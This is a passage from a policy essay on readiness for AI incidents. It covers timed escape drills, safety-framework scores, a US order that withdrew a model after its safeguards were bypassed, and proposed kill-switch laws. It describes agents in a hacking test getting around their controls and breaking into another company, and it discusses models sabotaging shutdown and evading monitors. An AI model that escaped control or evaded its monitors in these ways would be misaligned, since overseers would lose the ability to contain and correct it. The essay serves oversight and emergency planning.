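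| A full live drill in the past year | Yes | Doesn't mention one |
| A written plan with a trigger, a named incident commander and a 24-hour roster | Yes | Has plans, thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations; doesn't mention a single commander |
| Round-the-clock contacts with government agencies for particular risks | Yes | Doesn't mention them |

Anthropic gave only its links. The published survey shows no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta, and xAI didn't take part.

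OpenAI's best evidence of readiness is its 2025 withdrawal of an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users too much. Rolling back a product with hundreds of millions of users is better evidence than a drill, since nobody could arrange for it to go well. But OpenAI said at the time that the full rollback took about 24 hours, twice the limit in the survey.

Z.ai's answers look impressive but are hard to check, because the company hasn't published a safety framework and nobody outside it appears to have watched its drill. According to Future of Life Institute records, Z.ai reported most of the same measures for the previous edition of the index. Z.ai also lets people download some of its models, including the one that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack, and a 12-hour rollback covers only the copies on Z.ai's own service.

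The question's larger weakness is that its items cover only whether something exists, not how soon the company notices an escape or how often its staff make the right decision. OpenAI had on-call rotations in June, when it answered the survey or shortly after, but the people on call let the hacking test continue.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

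The criteria fall under four headings, none of which is emergency response: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the people who do so. The most relevant results concern the authority to stop development. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic documented an executive risk officer in detail, and the median score on that criterion was 0%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit.

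Mengesha, by contrast, says the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain firm commitments to halt. The criterion-by-criterion reading is more convincing, and subsequent events support it. The Future of Life Institute found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. An incident commander working at night can't act on a promise with that condition, because she has no way to find out what competitors are doing.

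The study scores companies' written commitments. A company with a thin framework may have an excellent response team, and a company with a detailed framework may equally have a poor one.

In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that studies safety practices at frontier developers, reviewed whether developers had published a plan for containing a model that resists human control. Few had, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*. Guidelight gave OpenAI 3 points out of 5, and gave Anthropic and Meta none. The companies objected that the review didn't count unpublished plans.

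The objection is partly fair, since a zero for publication doesn't mean that Anthropic has no plan. OpenAI got the best of these three scores in the same summer that its agents broke into another company, which also suggests that publishing plans is different from performing well. But when a company relies on an unpublished plan, outsiders have to take its word for it. None of the three assessments included timing a response or observing a drill.

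### Rehearsing the political aftermath

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe involving AI. They thought the most likely case was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

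*AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of the Axios article, reports that the companies are testing worst-case scenarios but that their planning concentrates on educating members of Congress, to influence the laws politicians would pursue after a disaster. Anthropic declined to comment.

NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* reports that OpenAI confirmed it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios. The company said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Its description fits a tabletop exercise better than a live drill, though OpenAI may hold both.

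Planning for the aftermath helps somewhat in an emergency, because officials who already understand the technology will give better orders, but it doesn't teach anyone to stop an agent. If executives really expect a catastrophe within a year, it seems reasonable to give the engineers on the night shift at least as much practice as the lobbyists.

### What would count as evidence?

An outsider would learn much more from an unannounced live drill than from a framework or a survey. Suppose an outside evaluator and two senior people at the developer know about the drill. They start five copies of a harmless agent in a test environment and give each a planted password. The agents use the passwords to log in to a machine they aren't supposed to reach, then to a server at a partner company that has agreed to act as the victim. Everyone else at the developer sees genuine alerts.

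The evaluator then records several times. Reporting them separately matters, because a single total would hide which part of the response failed.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | An agent takes its first forbidden step | A person acknowledges the alert | Staff have tuned the monitor to this kind of agent |
| Time to decide | A person acknowledges the alert | Someone orders a stop | Staff guess that it's a drill, so stopping feels free |
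| Time to halt | Someone orders a stop | The last of the five copies stops | The copies don't try to hide |
| Time to warn | Staff learn that an agent has reached the partner | A person at the partner confirms the warning | The partner was expecting a call |
| Time to repair | The drill ends | The same escape fails in a new drill | The repair blocks only that route |

Some drills should be false alarms, as at nuclear plants. These drills would involve strange but authorised activity, so that a team can't get a perfect record by always stopping everything immediately.

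Many of the drills should take place at weekends. OpenAI's staff had to react to their agents on 27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 20 September 2026, all Saturdays or Sundays. If such events were spread evenly across the week, the chance of all four falling on a weekend would be about 0.7%. Four dates are too few to prove a pattern, and this may be a coincidence, but agents may also get further when fewer people are watching.

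A manageable number of drills can demonstrate a modest success rate, but demonstrating a rate of 999 in 1,000 would take too many to be realistic. A developer would need 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that it stops at least 90% of staged escapes within half an hour. At one drill a week, this would take just under seven months and provide more evidence than any developer has published.

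The drills would cost little by the standards of the industry. If each takes 30 people two hours, 29 drills take 1,740 hours of staff time, or roughly one person's working year. If each also halts a training run for an hour, at the $2 million a day assumed earlier, the lost computing time costs about $2.4 million.

Staff who go through a surprise drill every week may start to assume that any alert is a drill and respond without urgency. Others may take a drill so seriously that they call the police or disconnect a hospital. The two insiders therefore need to be able to end a drill at any moment, and staff should treat every alert as real until one of them says otherwise. A company could also hold fewer drills with the whole team and test the night shift alone more often.

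### Who watches the drill?

An outside observer should choose the date and scenario of each drill so that the company can't set itself an easy one. The observer should also see the raw logs and talk to the people on duty afterwards without their managers. The observer should announce beforehand how many drills there will be, because otherwise a developer could hold 20 and publish the best five.

What outsiders learn also depends on the observer's contract. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators need its approval to publish the results of pre-release tests, to protect confidential information. METR published under such an arrangement and said the company's redactions hadn't changed its conclusions. But under the same terms, a company could withhold the result outsiders most need, that a drill failed. A better contract would let the company remove technical details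 but not the result.

Real incidents, such as the more than 80 that OpenAI has admitted to, can provide the same measurements without a staged exercise. An observer would have to check the times, since a company can shorten them by recording a later start for an incident.

### How much should a developer publish?

Publishing full details of a developer's readiness would help attackers. Copying a 2-terabyte model over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. If the company has published that it usually takes 40 minutes to notice and stop a large transfer, a thief knows he can probably finish. If it usually takes 12 minutes, he knows to find a faster connection or disable the alarm first.

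Models may also learn from published plans, because a detailed description of which actions trigger an alarm could end up in a later model's training data. A model that tends to evade its monitors might then do so more skilfully. Developers can try to filter such documents out, but other people will copy and discuss them.

Keeping a plan secret offers less protection than it seems to, though. In July OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems. An agent on the developer's network may be able to find an internal plan more easily than a member of the public could find a published one. The plan therefore has to work even if the model has read it. For example, the switch that halts the model could sit on a system the model can't reach. Cryptographers have long designed ciphers on the similar assumption that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key.

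Most of what outsiders need isn't sensitive. A developer can safely publish who may halt a model, how many drills it held, how often staff met the time limit, and which faults it has repaired. It should withhold the exact instructions it gives its monitors, the responders' contact details, and any fault it hasn't yet fixed. Response times are less clear-cut. The share of drills in which staff met a limit is useful to a regulator and would help a thief less than the typical time taken to stop a transfer.

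Mengesha proposes sharing the sensitive part through a registry of scenarios kept by a public authority. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do in every scenario and what condition would make them act. The scenarios could be public, but only the authority and the organisations involved would see the responses. The authority would look for gaps between the responses. For instance, a developer might plan to have its cloud company disconnect a model at once, while the cloud company plans to wait for a signed request.

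A company could file a good plan that it has no intention of following. Mengesha suggests that companies could post a bond and lose it if they fail to act when their own trigger is met. This would work for a clear trigger, such as an agent on another company's server. It could also tempt companies to file triggers that would almost never be met, so the authority would need the power to reject them. Drill results would make the registry more reliable, since they show whether a company can carry out the plan it filed.

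A public summary of those results could be quite short. An invented example:

> From January to June we held 26 unannounced drills, 8 of them at weekends. Staff halted every copy of the test agent within 30 minutes in 21 drills. In three of the five failures, nobody answered the first call. We have since added a second person to each night shift. When the observers repeated those three drills in July, staff met the 30-minute limit each time.

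A regulator learns from this that the company missed its limit in about one drill in five, why it did so, and that someone from outside has checked the fix, while an attacker learns little that is still true when he reads it.

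## Should a government be able to order a model shut down?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. On Tuesday 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against use for hacking. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

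The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy that Bloomberg saw. The White House gave Anthropic's executives less than 90 minutes to take the new model down, according to a New York Times report quoted in OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis*. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), says it did so within hours.

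### The disputed evidence

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that eight other models produced the same demonstration when the company tested them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used one of the others.

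Anthropic chose those tests and had a commercial interest in the result. The government's account differs. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and the company refused. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The letter didn't include that evaluation, so Anthropic couldn't respond to it and outsiders couldn't check it.

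### An emergency order under export law

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The government had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter cited two legal authorities. The first lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

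It isn't clear that using a model from abroad counts as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as a service, outside export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later, so a court had little time to settle the question.

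Export law is also poorly suited to an emergency because its restrictions depend on who receives a technology, while a dangerous model is dangerous whoever uses it. Taken literally, the order would have allowed American criminals to keep using Fable 5.

The order may also have made the problem harder to fix. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed for the repair. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. An emergency order should, from the start, exempt the people working on the response.

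### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, the day after the controls ended. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order was withdrawn after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers still face some disruption.

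Anthropic did not put a figure on customers' losses in either of its statements. It described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and Fable 5 was only three days old, which probably limited the damage. The loss was more serious for the partners using Mythos 5 to find and repair software flaws, because they went without it for two weeks while attackers kept whatever tools they already had.

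### What a law might allow

The main American proposals would replace this kind of improvised order with a defined power. None of them is law.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it covers a system only if the computing power to develop it would cost more than $100 million, and the company offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

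Such a company would have to keep the ability to refuse new requests, block accounts, reduce a model's computing power, disable single features, or shut the model down. It could also have to move dependent services to a backup. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures in proportion to the danger, but the company would carry them out itself. It would then have to preserve the weights and records, tell users where possible, and confirm that it had complied, which officials could check through audits and inspections.

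*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that California's government published on 18 November with advice from four outside experts, proposes that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would also have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CalMatters reports that the state could order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, and that large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

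Independent auditors would test models throughout training, development and release. The state would license these auditors and might assign them to companies, because an auditor that depends on a developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. Companies would report most safety incidents within 48 hours and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

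| | Commerce Department order | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | State officials |
| What sets it off | A reported way past the safeguards | Listed kinds of dangerous behaviour by a model, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |
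| What it can require | No access for foreign nationals without a licence | Anything from limiting access to a full shutdown | Several layers of intervention, including immediate shutdown |
| Status | In force from 12 to 30 June 2026 | Introduced in the House | Lawmakers can propose bills from 7 December 2026 |

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to shut it down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority", CalMatters reports.

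In February 2025, China instead added AI security incidents to its national emergency response plan, which covers disasters such as earthquakes and epidemics. Officials who already run the country's emergency system can therefore plan for AI within it, without waiting for a separate law. But listing these incidents doesn't settle who may shut down which model, or on what evidence. After the revision, Zhang and colleagues still suggested suspending access to dangerous models as one of the measures regulators might adopt.

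### The bill and the incidents of 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have applied to either of the summer's best-known cases. The behaviours it lists include sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding capabilities from monitors, pursuing a goal the developer never intended, and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights. The Fable 5 case matches none of these, because people had found a way to misuse a model that was doing what they asked.

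The attack on Hugging Face fits the list much better, since OpenAI's agents got around the controls on their test. But the CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* points out that the draft bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The more capable of the two models was also an internal prototype, so the requirement that outsiders can use the system might have excluded it.

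Some exemption for testing is reasonable. Developers test whether a model will sabotage a shutdown instruction, and if every such finding counted as an emergency, they would have a reason to test less. The exemption could end once an agent gets out of its test environment, so that the law would still cover a break-in at another company.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to a single incident, but the dates don't support this. The US House draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The early date may also explain why the draft handles the incident so badly.

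### The case for a government power

A developer has an incentive to delay a shutdown, because withdrawing a model costs it money while most of the harm from leaving it running falls on other people. Giving the decision to an incident commander helps, but the company still employs the commander, and its directors can change the rules.

A government can also make several companies act at once, which no single company can do. If three developers' models share a flaw, the first developer to withdraw its model loses customers to the other two and barely reduces the danger. An order to all three removes that disadvantage. Officials may also know from secret intelligence that an attack is under way.

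Even Anthropic argued, in its statement of 12 June, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. Rozenshtein recounts that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days earlier, based on third-party assessments and with protection against political favouritism.

However, officials are biased too. They will be blamed for an attack they could have prevented but won't bear the losses from a needless withdrawal, so they are likely to act too early. The Fable 5 order may be an example. A good law would therefore require officials to state their evidence and weigh the harm to customers before they act.

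### Can officials judge the danger?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government is very unlikely to be able to use a law like the AI Kill Switch Act quickly against cyber intrusions. He is probably right about the first hour of an agent's escape. By the time an official has understood the alert, the agent may have moved to another company's servers. A government order is more useful when a danger lasts for days, such as when a company keeps selling a model that helps people attack power grids.

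In those cases officials have time to run tests. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for methods of bypassing safeguards. It would score how much more a method lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. The first score matters most for a shutdown, and officials could estimate it in an afternoon by giving the same task to models already on sale. If those models do equally well, withdrawing one model achieves little.

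The Commerce Department has a unit that can do this work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is the company's account of their view, but it suggests that the government's problem was less a shortage of experts than the lack of a procedure for using them.

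### Abuse, and emergencies that don't end

The risk of political abuse is harder to dismiss, because the Fable 5 order followed months of conflict between Anthropic and the administration. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* recounts that President Trump banned federal agencies from using Claude in February 2026. A judge blocked the ban in March, calling it retaliation for protected speech, but an appeals court sided with the military in April. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later presented the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability.

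None of this proves that officials acted from spite. They may have believed the danger was real, and a company that receives a secret letter without reasons can't show that they didn't believe it. Published criteria that apply to every developer would make selective orders easier to spot. A law could let an order take effect at once but require a judge to review it within, say, 72 hours, seeing secret evidence in private if necessary.

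The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more worried about powers that outlast the emergency. Its article deals with state governors, whose emergency laws often let them suspend regulations and take private property after any "man-made" disaster. It recalls that during the COVID-19 pandemic Michigan's governor relied on a 1945 law that allowed indefinite extensions, until the state's supreme court struck it down. The institute recommends several limits:

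- Objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved, before a governor can use the powers.
- Approval by the legislature within a short period, such as 14 days, or the declaration lapses.
- A fixed end date, with a new vote and new evidence for each renewal.
- A list of the tools that officials may use in an AI emergency, leaving out the most sweeping ones.

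Under the 14-day rule, the Fable 5 order would have lapsed on 26 June unless legislators had approved it. A shorter limit would save more money. At $1 million an hour, the invented figure from the earlier Friday example, an 18-day withdrawal would cost $432 million, while one that ended after 72 hours because no new evidence had emerged would cost $72 million.

An independent finding may take too long in the worst cases. Cato would not let a developer's internal warning justify emergency powers without outside scrutiny, but the developer often has the only evidence at first. Legislators could allow a 72-hour shutdown order based on the best evidence available and require an independent finding to extend it, which would limit the damage from a mistaken order.

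### Would a mandatory switch create a new weakness?

CyberScoop's article compares the proposed kill switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with guaranteed government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the following year. The article argues that a compulsory kill switch would likewise build a point of failure into banks, power grids and water systems that depend on AI.

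The comparison is weak for models that customers use over the internet. Their developers can already cut off access, as Anthropic did in June, and the bill wouldn't give Homeland Security a connection to their servers. Still, an attacker who could take over the shutdown system, or impersonate a government official, might switch off a model that hospitals rely on. A developer that receives an order by phone should call back on a number it already has and require two people to carry out the order.

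CyberScoop's point about foreign customers is stronger. The June order cut off every foreign national at once, which gives a European hospital a reason to avoid American models. Requiring backups would reduce the harm, but foreign customers would still have to trust a government they can't vote for. An order could also give hospitals more time to switch than it gives the public.

### Models beyond any order

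A shutdown order has little effect on a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers, or whose developer is in another country. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* quotes a contributor who thinks a switch assumes a central point of control that AI doesn't have, and who prefers continuous independent audits backed by penalties. But an audit can't recall a published model either, and someone would still have to shut down a hosted model that an audit found dangerous.

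A government power to shut down models would be limited but still useful. Many of the most capable models run only on systems their developers control, so a shutdown can deny attackers those models until comparable ones are available elsewhere. That might give software companies several months to repair the flaws that a model could exploit. The benefit disappears when an equally capable model is freely available, so officials should have to show which capabilities the order would deny attackers.

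Thierer also fears that companies would do no more than a legal standard required, when they might otherwise compete on safety. This would be a serious drawback if they were already doing more than a law would require. But in the Future of Life Institute's survey, only Z.ai said it had run a full live drill in the past year, so a legal minimum would probably raise standards at several companies.

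### How fast could a developer obey?

A government can set a deadline of 90 minutes, but whether the developer can meet it depends on how well it has prepared. The times below come from an invented example in which a government orders a developer to withdraw a widely used model on a Friday evening.

| Step | Prepared company | Unprepared company |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the order is genuine | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
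| Reach someone with authority to carry it out | 5 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Find everywhere the model is running | 5 minutes | 4 hours |
| Warn hospitals and other critical customers | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| Move customers to the previous model and switch off the new one | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Check that nothing is still running | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Total | 1 hour 20 minutes | 9 hours 15 minutes |

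The unprepared company could meet the deadline only by skipping steps, probably starting with the warnings to hospitals. It might also report success too early, as OpenAI's staff did in July 2026 when they overlooked a saved version of a model that was still in use. If the government had ordered that shutdown, OpenAI would have wrongly told it that the shutdown was complete.

Preparation also determines how narrow an order can be. Everyone lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals. A law that requires officials to choose the mildest sufficient measure won't help if the developer can only shut the model down for everyone. The bill's list of separate abilities, such as blocking accounts and disabling single features, is therefore at least as important as the power to order a shutdown.

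Preparation affects whether a fine works. Reason reports that under the bill, a company would face fines of up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. In the Friday example, withdrawing the model without a replacement cost $2.7 million an hour more than keeping it on sale with restrictions, or about $65 million a day. If the company bore that cost, paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. With the previous model ready to take over, obeying cost only about $17 million a day more, which is less than the maximum fine.

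A state could test these preparations by issuing a practice shutdown order. An official would call the developer's emergency number without warning and give a code that marks the call as an exercise. The company would then move 1% of its customers, excluding hospitals and emergency services, to the previous model while the official timed each step. A test on 1% can't show that the older model could handle everyone, so the company would also have to prove that it has enough computing power in reserve.
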